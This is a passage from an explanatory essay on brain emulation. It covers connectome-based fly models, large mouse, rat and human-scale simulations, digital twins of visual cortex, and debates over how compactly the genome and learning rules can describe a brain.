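| Links from brain neurons to movements | Chosen by hand, using a few of more than 1,000 command neurons |
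| Leg movements in walking | Software trained to imitate real flies |
| Nerve cord | Missing |
| Hunger, learning and hormones | Largely missing |

In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command to walk into movements of six legs. In Eon's fly, the trained software does this. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a viewer could not tell if a three-line script replaced the brain and made the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. That is a fair criticism of the video as evidence, but it doesn't show that the brain model contributes nothing, since Shiu had already tested its feeding and grooming circuits without a body.

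Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington made the same point with an experiment. They connected a simulation of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained a network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The trained network learned to walk on six legs, and the worm's brain supplied enough varied activity for it to use. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* attributes the learning to the worm's brain itself.

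One way to test a virtual fly is to replace its connectome with a random network and see whether it behaves worse. Shiu's team did this for feeding in 2024, and shuffled connections almost never worked. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model that Eon borrowed, said Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its walking fly would pass this test. Shiu accepted that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

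Andregg had also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" on X, but The Verge's reporter could not work out what it meant. The figure probably comes from Shiu's earlier result, which is a score for predictions about a brain without a body. Andregg defended the word "upload" by saying there are different levels of it. Preserving Hope replies that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, and so is any other model that uses real wiring. Carboncopies favours copying brains, but its *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* objects to the claim and calls for agreed tests of success.

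### Fly brains that play video games

On 3 September 2026, Janelia, Google and a group in Cambridge released one missing part, the connectome of the male fly. It joins the brain to the nerve cord, so researchers can trace a signal from the eyes to the circuits that move the legs (Virtual Fly Brain, *The first complete map of a male fly's entire central nervous system*, 2026). This matters because the brain doesn't control the legs alone. Another map of brain and nerve cord, published in June, revealed many local circuits that each handle part of a movement (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*). Simulations of the nerve cord's wiring can already produce rhythmic leg signals, so modellers may eventually be able to discard the trained walking software.

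The map's main use is in ordinary research. HHMI Janelia expects it to spare biologists from finding the circuits behind a behaviour one at a time, and researchers can now compare male and female brains synapse by synapse. But the public heard more about developers using the map to play video games. Within days, Alex Wormuth had connected it to the shooting game Doom. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* explains that his program feeds each frame of the game into the fly's sensory neurons and converts the resulting activity into movements. Another developer, Jessica Paquette, used the map to play Super Mario 64. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly’s Brain* (2026) reports that Mario jumps and keeps bumping into walls in her video.

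In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find behind the demonstrations and found that most do not run a complete loop from the senses through the brain to movement. One fly plays Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music. It hardly uses what it sees, and its developer said that it had overtrained on one song and could not play others. Other projects add a flexible trained program on top of the connectome or train the connectome's own connection strengths. In both cases, training could probably have produced the same gameplay with a different network.

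Mineault enjoys the games and hopes that some will lead to real science. He considers a full loop through an unaltered connectome an unsolved research problem, though the nerve cord map makes it more approachable. The map gives modellers the fly's own route from brain to muscles, so they no longer have to invent one, but they still have to guess how strong its synapses are.

### Models that cannot remember

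A real fly that gets an electric shock along with a smell will avoid that smell afterwards. Shiu's model could not learn this, because the number of synapses sets the strength of each connection in the model, and that strength never changes. Only the voltages change, and they return to rest within a fraction of a second unless neurons keep exciting each other. After a thousand tastes of sugar, the model would respond to the next one exactly as it did to the first.

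Wormuth tried to work around this in Doom. Whenever the player takes damage, his program stimulates two of the simulated fly's dopamine neurons. In a living fly, dopamine from such neurons changes the strength of synapses, so the animal learns what to avoid. A model can't learn this way unless the programmer adds a rule for how dopamine changes synapses, because the wiring map doesn't contain one.

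Software trains the visual model by measuring its errors on thousands of film frames and adjusting all 734 numbers. This does the job that evolution and development do for a fly before it first sees. The numbers then stay fixed, so the model can't learn from experience as a fly can. The worm models can't either, and even Haspel's ambitious plan would not change that. Real worms can learn, for example, to avoid bacteria that have made them ill.

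A connectome shows synapses at one moment, so it may preserve some of what an animal had learned before it died, but not how it would have learned anything else. To model that, researchers would have to measure how each type of synapse changes with experience in living animals, over hours or days instead of minutes. Leaving learning out may be acceptable in a model of a fly because, as Mineault notes, fly brains are wired in much the same way from one animal to the next, and much of their function comes from that wiring. In the cortex of a mammal, far more of the function comes from learning.

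## What have attempts on mouse and human brains shown?

Nobody has come close to copying a mouse or human brain. Supercomputers can run as many simple model neurons as a human brain contains, but modelers had to fill in nearly all the wiring by rule or at random. Some of the best predictions of activity in a mammal's cortex come from trained artificial neural networks that aren't designed to copy its neurons.

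### Markram's ten-year promise

Henry Markram became known for studying synapses. According to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, he was one of the first to systematically vary the delay between two neurons' spikes and see how the synapse between them changed. In 2005 he founded the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and equipped it with an IBM supercomputer. His team began by modeling a small column of rat cortex containing about 10,000 neurons. They gave each model neuron a realistic branching shape and the ion channels it needs to produce spikes, then placed synapses where the branches of two neurons came close enough to touch.

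The column was running by 2009, when Markram told an audience in Oxford that he could build a human brain in ten years. A human brain has 8.6 million times as many neurons as the column, so the model would have had to double 23 times, or about once every five months. This rate is more than twice as fast as Kurzweil's yearly doubling.

Markram thought researchers could measure samples of those neurons and synapses, work out the rules by which the brain assembles itself, and use software to fill in the rest, since he didn't expect anyone to measure them all in time. His promise therefore depended on the rules being few enough to find within a decade and accurate enough to replace a wiring map.

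### The dispute over IBM's cat brain

In November 2009, Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM announced a simulation with 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has. It ran hundreds of times slower than a living brain. Markram wrote to a senior IBM executive and called the claim a hoax. He complained that Modha's neurons were points without branches or detailed ion channels, and that simulating a billion connected points was no great achievement for anyone with a big enough computer.

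Markram was right that IBM had not built a cat's brain. The model's wiring followed statistics from cat visual cortex rather than the wiring of any actual cat, and the model had not learned any of a cat's behavior. But Markram's team had also inferred most of the connections in its column, and his more detailed neurons required more measurements. If each neuron in a human brain needs the 50,000 adjustable numbers that Schons gives for a detailed model, the whole brain needs 4.3 quadrillion. Neurons of the same type can share many of these numbers, but researchers still have to find out which ones.

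In 2012, Modha's group went on to simulate 530 billion simple neurons, six times as many as a human brain has, with more than 100 trillion synapses. The simulation ran about 1,500 times slower than real time and produced nothing resembling human thought, so a large neuron count is little evidence that a simulation replicates a brain.

### A billion euros for a human brain

In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes, each eligible for up to a billion euros over ten years. The project was to gather data from many laboratories, build computing platforms to combine them, and use the platforms to simulate a human brain. It would also develop computer chips modelled on neurons and look for new ways to classify brain diseases. Blue Brain continued separately with Swiss money.

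Many neuroscientists thought it was too early to simulate a human brain. Peter Dayan, then at University College London, called the goal "radically premature". In 2014 the project's leaders dropped cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and language, from the core programme. That July, more than 150 scientists sent the Commission an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and the way Markram and his colleagues ran it, and hundreds more signed later.

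A mediation committee largely agreed with them. In early 2015 the project's board abolished the three-man executive committee through which Markram had led the project, and cognitive neuroscience returned to it. The project then concentrated on building tools for other researchers. Mineault concludes that governance and a clear vision matter, and that problems with them can be visible early.

The project ended in September 2023 after costing about €600 million. It left a detailed atlas of the human brain, two large computers that imitate networks of spiking neurons, and software that models the brains of individual people with epilepsy. Doctors have been testing whether those models can help surgeons find where a patient's seizures start. The models represent whole patches of brain tissue as single units, which is far coarser than what Markram had in mind. According to Cortex Signals' *EBRAINS*,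 the project's most important legacy is EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers share brain data and models, rather than a digital brain.

The Human Brain Project abandoned Markram's plan after less than two years, so it was not a complete test of the plan. Blue Brain continued his approach until it closed at the end of 2024, so it gives a better idea of where the plan could have led.

### What 4.2 million detailed neurons added

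Blue Brain published a model of 31,000 neurons in 2015. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and Courcol, 2026) describes Blue Brain's largest detailed model of rat cortex, which has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. It covers eight areas that process touch and other sensations from the body. A rat's brain has about 200 million neurons, so the model includes about 2 per cent of them.

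Going from 10,000 neurons in 2009 to 4.2 million in 2026 takes 8.7 doublings, or one every two years, which is faster than most growth rates in neuroscience. Reaching the size of a human brain at that rate would take another 28 years, and the result would be no more accurate than the rules used to fill it in.

The model's size also seems to have mattered less than its builders might have hoped. A companion paper, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, describes experiments on the simulated cortex to learn how the network's organisation shapes its activity. In an assessment that the journal eLife published with the paper, reviewers found the results solid and the software valuable to other scientists, but thought the team could probably have obtained the same results with "a much smaller portion of the model".

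Large models can still be useful despite that criticism. A modeller who wants to know how several areas of cortex work together has to include several areas, and may discover only afterwards that one would have been enough. But if a small piece gives the same answers, extending the model to the rest of the brain may not teach us more, so researchers need to use large models for questions that a small piece can't answer.

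Blue Brain's staff also had difficulty deciding how unpredictable their simulated neurons should be. A real neuron may respond differently to the same signal each time, so modellers add randomness. When a writer for Scientific American asked one of the project's neuroscientists how anyone would find the right amount and kind, she answered that "we can never know what's the right kind of variability". "Never" is probably too strong, because researchers can repeat a stimulus many times and measure how much a living neuron's response varies. But they have done this for only a small fraction of the cells in any mammal's brain, and the measurements don't separate noise from variation caused by unrecorded signals.

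### A whole mouse cortex on a supercomputer

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with about 158,000 nodes. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on it, told GeekWire that each simulated neuron is a tree with hundreds of compartments, so the model has much of the detail that Markram found missing from IBM's. One second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds to simulate. Arkhipov said such detailed simulations are often thousands of times slower than real time.

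The team used databases of cell types and of connections between brain regions, since no one has a complete wiring map of a mouse cortex. The model leaves out plasticity and neuromodulators, and its sensory input is crude. Arkhipov said modellers need much more data to add these features properly. He said they could now use the simulation to try out guesses.

Plasticity would also make the computer's speed more important. A researcher can find out a lot from a few simulated seconds of a brain at rest, but an animal learns over days. At 32 times slower than real time, a week of learning would take more than seven months to simulate.

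Arkhipov estimates that Fugaku could hold an equally detailed model of a macaque's whole brain, which has 6 billion neurons. But he cautioned GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be unfinished or wrong. This applies even more strongly to the simulations with as many neurons as a human brain.

### Human-sized models with random synapses

One of the largest of these is by Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*. They simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, using 11.2 million processor cores. They built the network in four steps:

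1. They divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and used MRI scans to estimate how many neurons each block should contain.
2. They used diffusion MRI, which detects how water moves along bundles of nerve fibres, to estimate how likely neurons in one block are to connect to each of the others.
3. They gave every block a standard small circuit of simple neurons like those in Shiu's fly model.
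4. They let the program choose individual connections at random within these probabilities, and draw the strength and delay of each synapse from a bell curve.

Because of step 4, the program doesn't have to store all 100 trillion synapses in the computer's memory. Each time a neuron fires, the program can recalculate that neuron's connections from the same starting number, called a random seed, and get the same result. In a test on part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use by 78 per cent.

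The program can regenerate its synapses from a seed because they contain almost no information of their own. Twenty thousand blocks form about 400 million ordered pairs, counting each block paired with itself, so the scans supply at most 400 million connection probabilities, or one for every 250,000 synapses. In a living brain, synapses store much of what a person has learned, and nobody could regenerate them from a seed. The program would no longer save memory if its synapses changed with learning, because it would have to store every change.

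Feng and colleagues left plasticity out because they thought biologists didn't yet know enough to set its rules across a whole brain. Their model brain is at rest, and random background spikes help keep its neurons active. They ran two versions, one meant to represent an epileptic brain and the other a healthy one, then plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four blocks. Firing was more irregular and clustered in the epileptic version. They acknowledge that such simulations don't match fMRI signals well, but expect better models of how neural activity affects blood flow to narrow the gap.

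Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, estimate that the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold a similar number of synapses, 100 trillion, and 20 billion neurons, about as many as the human cortex has. They tested how well their software scales on a randomly connected network. Their network with realistic structure, a model of 32 areas of macaque cortex, had only 4.1 million neurons and ran about 15 times slower than real time.

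| Model | Neurons | Each neuron | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain, 2024 | 127,000 | A point | Complete map of one fly's brain |
| Rat cortex, Blue Brain, 2026 | 4.2 million | A branching tree | Rules based on samples and atlases |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku, 2025 | Nearly 10 million | A tree of hundreds of compartments | Databases of cell types and regional connections |
| Cat-sized cortex, IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | A point | Statistics from cat visual cortex |
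| Human-sized brain, LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | A point | MRI scans and random choices |

The fly model is the only one in the table based on a complete wiring map, and researchers have checked its predictions about particular neurons in living animals more thoroughly than those of the other models. It also simulates the fewest neurons, so neuron count alone is a poor measure of progress.

Simulations of simple neurons reached the scale of a human brain years ago, and simulations of detailed neurons are getting close to the scale of a monkey's brain. These results rebut the sceptics' objection that computers would be too slow. But a forecast that extrapolates computing power alone will set too early a date for replicating a brain, because modellers are now waiting mainly for biological data.

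### A cubic millimetre with wiring and activity

The best data of this kind from a mammal come from MICrONS, which matched the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex to a map of their wiring. According to Lab Manager, more than 150 scientists worked on the project, and one compared the result to a Google map of a grain of sand.

The recordings alone are too short to show what each neuron does. A mouse can watch only a limited number of film clips in a week, and it is dead by the time researchers have seen its wiring, so they cannot run new tests that the wiring suggests. They therefore built a digital twin, a trained model that predicts how the recorded neurons would respond to films the mouse never saw.

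Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and their colleagues published the method in *Nature* in April 2025. They trained an artificial neural network to predict brain activity, using more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching action films. Weiler compares the approach to the one behind ChatGPT, with brain activity in place of text, in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*.

The network first estimates what reaches the mouse's eye, based on the picture on the screen and where the mouse is looking. It also accounts for behaviour, such as running, that changes how strongly visual neurons respond. A large shared part of the network, the core, then picks out features of the moving image. Each recorded neuron has its own small set of numbers that determine which features, in which part of the image, make it respond.

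The core is the same for all the mice. To make a twin of a new mouse, the team keeps the core and fits only the parts that differ between animals, which requires much less data than starting from scratch. They made a twin of the MICrONS mouse this way.

### How well does the twin predict?

A neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same clip, so even a perfect model of its average response would not match every recording. The team corrected for this by comparing the model's accuracy with the best that any model could achieve:

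**score = correlation between prediction and recording ÷ highest correlation possible**

The twin was more accurate than earlier models of the same kind when tested on new films. Accuracy here is the correlation between a neuron's predicted and recorded activity, divided by the highest correlation any prediction could reach given the variation between repeats. If that limit is 0.5, a model that reaches 0.4 scores 0.8.

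It also did well on many kinds of images that were missing from its training. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that earlier models of the visual cortex could predict responses only to the type of stimulus they had trained on. The tests included visual noise and fields of dots moving in the same direction, which look nothing like action films, so a model that had merely memorised how neurons respond to such films should have failed.

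More surprisingly, the team could predict a neuron's type and some features of its branches from the numbers the twin had fitted to that neuron's responses, even though the team had trained it only on activity. Neurons that look different apparently function differently enough for their responses to differ too.

Tolias told Stanford Medicine that he expects researchers to make twins of at least some regions of the human brain one day. His claim is much smaller than Markram's because it covers less of the brain and requires the model to do less.

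### Predicting a neuron without explaining it

The digital twin calculates a neuron's activity from the film and the mouse's behaviour. In the mouse, the neuron responds to signals from other neurons. The twin can predict those neurons' activity separately but does not use it in the calculation, so its internal steps need not resemble what happens in the brain. In the terms used for copying brains, this makes it a simulation rather than an emulation.

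Suppose neuron A excites neuron B, and both respond to upward motion. The twin can predict both responses almost perfectly. If a researcher silences A in the living mouse, B may stop responding, or other inputs may keep it responding. The twin cannot predict which will happen, because it contains no connection from A to B. A model with the correct wiring and synapse strengths would predict the result.

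Like the fly models, the mouse twin can't learn from experience. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) describes a full digital twin as one that recreates a single brain and keeps its ability to learn and adapt. By that definition, nobody has built one of any mammal. The mouse twin covers a small part of the brain and models only vision.

But an unexplained prediction can help researchers find an explanation. They can show the twin millions of images, far more than they could show a mouse, and look for the ones that most excite a chosen neuron. Tolias told Stanford Medicine that an accurate model lets researchers run many more experiments and then repeat the best ones in a living brain.

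The MICrONS researchers used their twin in this way to study which neurons connect to each other. They used it to identify the features each neuron responds to most and, separately, the part of the scene it responds to, then compared both with the wiring map. Neurons that respond to similar features were more likely to connect, and this mattered more than whether they respond to the same part of the scene. This is the kind of general rule about wiring that Markram had hoped to find, and discovering it took both the map and the predictive model. The rule doesn't yet specify which individual neurons connect, so it could not replace a map.

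### Stanford's plan to model human brains

Nobody can record 75,000 single neurons in a healthy person's cortex, so human digital twins have to rely on data from scanners outside the skull. In March 2026 Meta released a digital twin, described in *Introducing TRIBE v2*, that predicts fMRI responses to complex stimuli. Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute plans a much larger collection of data through the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which it launched on 2 November.

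The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person. Private donors are funding the project, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount. As of 11 November, the researchers were still waiting for an ethics board to let them recruit participants.

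They will use two kinds of scanner because neither is good enough alone. Chan (2026) explains in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that a powerful type of fMRI shows where activity occurs but is too slow to show exactly when. The other scanner, a wearable helmet, detects the tiny magnetic fields that currents in neurons produce. It is accurate to the millisecond but poor at locating the source. Participants will use the two scanners one after the other, so the model will have to combine recordings from different occasions.

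Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) lists ten rounds of experiments, each adding another set of mental abilities. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer memory questions and describe what they experienced. The team will train a model on the results, test it on conditions not used in training and on other laboratories' data, and check whether it outperforms simpler models. The data and models will be free for other researchers to use.

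The Transmitter reports that questions remain about whether the project is scientifically useful and feasible. Collecting the data looks manageable, as 14,000 hours over five years is about 54 hours a week. The harder part is the team's "super-resolution hypothesis", which is that a model forced to match the data from both scanners and the participants' behaviour will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can, rivalling recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

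This is difficult even with a few neurons. If a scanner shows that 20 out of 40 neurons are active, there are about 138 billion possible combinations. An fMRI scanner's resolution is about a millimetre, and a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons. Precise timing and behaviour will rule out many combinations, and a trained model may learn which of the others are more likely. But several could still fit all the data equally well, as with the fish whose different synapses produced the same behaviour. Only electrodes can show whether the model's choice is correct, and surgeons place those in people only for medical reasons, such as locating the source of seizures.

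The team also hopes to use the model in medicine. Daniel Yamins, one of the researchers, asks where doctors should intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. Answering that requires predicting how the brain responds to an intervention, and recordings of people watching films may not contain enough information about this. Doctors could test the model's predictions on a few existing treatments that stimulate the brain from outside.

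Even if the twin disappoints, it may give forecasters a measurement they lack. The Stanford team plans to plot scaling curves, which show how much a model's predictions improve as it trains on more data. If accuracy rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of the data, it will improve only linearly while the data grow exponentially, the pattern Linden described for insight. Going from 1,000 to 14,000 hours of data is fewer than four doublings, so it would bring fewer than four such gains.

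## Can brain function be reproduced without copying a brain or fully understanding one?

Engineers have already reproduced many of the brain's abilities without copying a brain or fully understanding one. AI systems now write software, hold conversations and prove theorems, and the people who built them used almost none of the brain maps and recordings that neuroscientists have collected. Several writers had argued that something like this was possible because the rules by which a brain grows and learns are far simpler than the adult brain they produce. It is less certain that this approach can reproduce everything a human brain does. AI still needs far more data than a person to learn most things, and it controls robots clumsily.

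### How much design fits in a genome?

Kurzweil's case for a simple design, which he used against the complexity brake, starts from the size of the human genome. DNA is a sequence of chemical letters of four kinds, so each letter carries two bits of information. The genome has about 3 billion letters:

**3 billion letters × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 750 million bytes**

Kurzweil rounds this up to 800 million. Much of the genome is repetition, including one sequence that appears hundreds of thousands of times. In a chapter of his 2005 book, reprinted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, he estimated that the genome contains only 30 to 100 million bytes of unique information, perhaps two thirds of which describes the brain. Edge's *One Half an Argument* gives an earlier figure of 23 million bytes, and in 2010 he gave 50 million, half of it for the brain. He equated those 25 million bytes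 with a million lines of code.

Kurzweil estimated that an adult brain contains thousands of trillions of bytes of information, at least 100 million times as much as its design. He attributed the difference to the way the brain grows, by applying simple rules over and over with some randomness each time. The formula for the Mandelbrot set, *z* = *z*² + *c*, for example, has only a few symbols, but applying it repeatedly produces an endlessly detailed picture. He argued that the genome describes four types of cell and a basic pattern for the cerebellum, and that the growing brain repeats this pattern several billion times with small random variations. Experience then makes these variations meaningful.

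One step in the arithmetic is wrong. Kurzweil wrote that lossless compression, which keeps every letter recoverable, could shrink the genome to 50 million bytes, or 0.13 bits per letter. *Disk-based genome sequencing data compression* (2014) reports that specialised lossless programs compressed DNA data to only 1.5 to 1.8 bits per letter. At that rate, a human genome would take 560 to 675 million bytes. *Hecate* (2026), which describes a newer program, mentions "disappointing bounds" on compression without a reference genome. Getting to 50 million bytes means discarding DNA that seems to do nothing, which requires a judgement about biology.

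The mistake barely affects the argument. Even the uncompressed genome is more than a million times smaller than Kurzweil's figure for an adult brain, so it can't list the brain's connections one by one. *Neuroscience under a quantitative progress studies perspective*, the 2022 proposal for measuring what neuroscientists still have to find out, extends the estimate to include what a person learns. It estimates that less than 300 million bytes could describe an adult brain well enough to reproduce human intelligence. However, this assumes that somebody can recognise and discard everything irrelevant.

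### A genome works only inside a cell

The developmental biologist PZ Myers attacked Kurzweil's argument in 2010. He wrote that the genome holds a set of molecular tools and the conditions for using them, but no plan of a brain. The brain takes shape as billions of cells signal to each other and respond to their surroundings. His examples included RHEB, a small protein that helps control how cells multiply. The sequence of its 184 amino acids can be written in 138 bytes, but biologists had to do experiments to learn its function, which depends on the other proteins it interacts with.

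Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He said he had cited the genome's size only to rebut people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. In a passage that Skepticblog quotes, he added that the genome limits the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment".

Myers (2010) also rejected this limit in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*. He argued that if a seed of information starts a process that keeps adding more, the size of the seed doesn't limit the complexity of the result. Similarly, the number of transistors in a processor doesn't show that operating systems and computer games must be simple.

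The processor example misses its target, since software reaches a processor from outside, as experience reaches a brain, and Kurzweil had excluded experience. Myers's point about cells is stronger. A recipe can be short if the cook already knows how to make a white sauce, and a genome can be short because a fertilised egg already contains the machinery to read it. A programmer who wanted to grow a brain from a genome on a computer would have to supply that machinery as well:

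**length of program = length of genome + length of a program that simulates how cells read it**

Nobody knows how long the second part is. It could be fairly short, because the laws of chemistry are compact. But a program that used only those laws would have to simulate every molecule in a growing body, which no computer can do. To take shortcuts, the programmer would need to know a lot of biology.

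A short description can also be hard to find. Someone who saw only a picture of the Mandelbrot set might study it for years without guessing the formula. The size of the genome is a reason to expect compact rules of growth and learning, but it doesn't show how long people will take to discover them. Myers similarly complained that Kurzweil had no way to measure how much people know now or how much they need to know.

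### Short recipes and long results

Artificial neural networks offer more direct evidence, because engineers know both how they are built and what training produces. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Training then sets millions of weights, the numbers that determine how strongly the network's units affect each other. Researchers can read every weight, yet nobody can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights.

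They suggest the reason is that the world has no short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such rules for the board game Go, despite many instruction books. They roughly estimate that 10^1600 games of Go are reasonably probable. If each fact ruled out half of the remaining games, it would take about 5,300 facts to narrow them down to one.

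Similarly, no formula generates everyday knowledge, so a brain or a network has to store it. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and knows comparable things about roughly 30,000 kinds of object. Researchers have shrunk image-recognition networks to about 100,000 adjustable numbers, but people find the small versions no easier to understand.

Lillicrap and Kording think that people can understand the recipe, which has three main parts:

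- the **architecture**, or how the units connect before training
- the **objective**, or the score that training tries to improve
- the **learning rule**, or how each error changes the weights

Each can be written in a few equations. They want neuroscientists to look for the brain's equivalents and to ask how the brain learns to work rather than how it works. Researchers who map wiring would then concentrate on large-scale anatomy and repeated circuit patterns, which genes probably specify. They would focus less on the exact connections between individual neurons, which probably depend on learning.

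If they are right, building a machine that learns the way a brain does requires much less knowledge than explaining an adult brain. But this would not make it easier to copy a particular person, because no short description could capture everything that person has learned.

Lillicrap and Kording present their view as a conjecture. They allow that someone may invent a language that makes trained networks understandable, that brains may be more modular than artificial networks, or that a future AI may understand what humans can't. Later work provides some support for both sides. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly learns to solve new ones. The network usually becomes simpler inside as this happens, so training can sometimes produce a compact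 method that people might be able to understand. But the paper calls research on the inner workings of networks "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on a framework.

### Byrnes: a simple job for a baffling circuit

Steven Byrnes, who also wrote the 2021 rebuttal of Dettmers's computing estimate, makes a bolder claim in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's. Byrnes argues that nobody may ever understand how some brain circuits work, but that people can still find out what useful thing a circuit does and write a program that does the same.

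His clearest example is a circuit of about 30 neurons in crabs and lobsters. Eve Marder's laboratory and others have studied it for decades, with a complete wiring diagram, and still can't fully explain how it works. The circuit's job is to produce a rhythm, and a programmer can do that in one line:

**output = sin(2π × cycles per second × time)**

Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cerebral cortex. He sees it as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, makes predictions and chooses actions that increase rewards. He thinks any process that helps it do this better must do so for a reason people can understand. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks instincts are located. Evolution would have kept an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, even if nobody could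 simply explain what it is for.

Byrnes even expected the principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the nervous system of a worm with 100 neurons. A commenter objected that he was comparing a few human abilities with everything the worm's neurons do. Byrnes agreed that the worm is far simpler when like is compared with like, and he added a paragraph to clarify this. He still claims that explaining a chosen ability is easier than explaining every way in which a nervous system helps an animal survive, and this weaker claim is enough for his argument.

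Go is a bigger problem for Byrnes, because judging a position is clearly useful, yet nobody can write readable code that does it well. He can answer with a distinction he draws in the comments between a learning algorithm and what it has learned. He thinks AGI mainly requires the algorithm, which brings him close to Lillicrap and Kording. But his case then depends on the neocortex having a compact learning algorithm that people can discover. He called his belief that people already vaguely understand it a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling", and guessed that it would lead to AGI within a few decades.

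One of Byrnes's examples of a problem that resists explanation is out of date. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked for the largest number of 1s that a very simple program with a given number of internal states can write before it stops. Byrnes noted that nobody knew the answer even for five states. In 2024 an online group of researchers settled that case with a computer-checked proof. A long run of failures to understand a problem is therefore weak evidence that it will stay incomprehensible.

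### What AI took from neuroscience

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work as agents, alone or in large teams, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Some ideas in their design came from neuroscience, but most of those were borrowed long ago.

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described neurons as simple units that fire when enough of their inputs are active. Today's artificial neurons descend from this model. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that learning strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in one small part of a scene, and others that seemed to combine such signals. In 1980 Kunihiko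 Fukushima built an artificial network modeled on these cells, a forerunner of the networks that later transformed image recognition. Research on animal learning also helped inspire reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to repeat actions that earn rewards.

None of these ideas required a large recording or a complete wiring map. Hubel and Wiesel recorded one neuron at a time. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once with electrodes has since grown several-thousandfold, but that growth contributed almost nothing to language models. Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind those models, in 2017 to improve machine translation. Engineers train it with backpropagation, which sends error signals backwards through the network in a way that brains probably can't.

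Galois' *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"* compares AI to the car, which replaced the horse without copying every detail of it. It also lists features of the brain that machine-learning engineers have largely ignored. These omissions may turn out not to matter, though a pessimist could take them as a sign that AGI is far off.

Language models fit Lillicrap and Kording's account well, since they come from a short recipe and an enormous amount of data, and nobody can fully explain the result. They test Byrnes's argument less directly, because he expected people to reach AGI by working out the brain's high-level algorithms, and the engineers who built language models largely skipped that step. In June 2026 he wrote that AGI, as he uses the term, still doesn't exist.

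### Learning from little

A machine can match a person's abilities without learning them the way a person does. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that people hear and read about 200 million words by adulthood, while developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), at least 50,000 times as much language.

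Some people reply that evolution did the brain's early training. Patel answers that the genome is far too small to hold as much learned knowledge as leading models, which take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings and goals for learning. Others point out that children also see, hear and touch the world. Patel accepts that this raises a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but notes that blind and deaf people, who miss much of this input, are just as intelligent.

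Prior knowledge explains part of the gap, whatever its source. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised objects such as ladders and monsters in a simple video game, and the time people took to finish it rose from under two minutes to more than 20. A trained language model also has prior knowledge, and can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example, so comparing it with an experienced adult is fairer than comparing an untrained network with one. Even then, Patel argues, developers have to pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new professional skill, whereas an educated person can learn a new programming language without 100 different teachers.

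Larger networks learn more from each example, but Patel doubts that size alone will close the gap. A formula from 2022 relates a language model's error to its number of weights, *N*, and the number of tokens in its training data, *D*:

**error = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^0.34 + *B* ÷ *D*^0.28**

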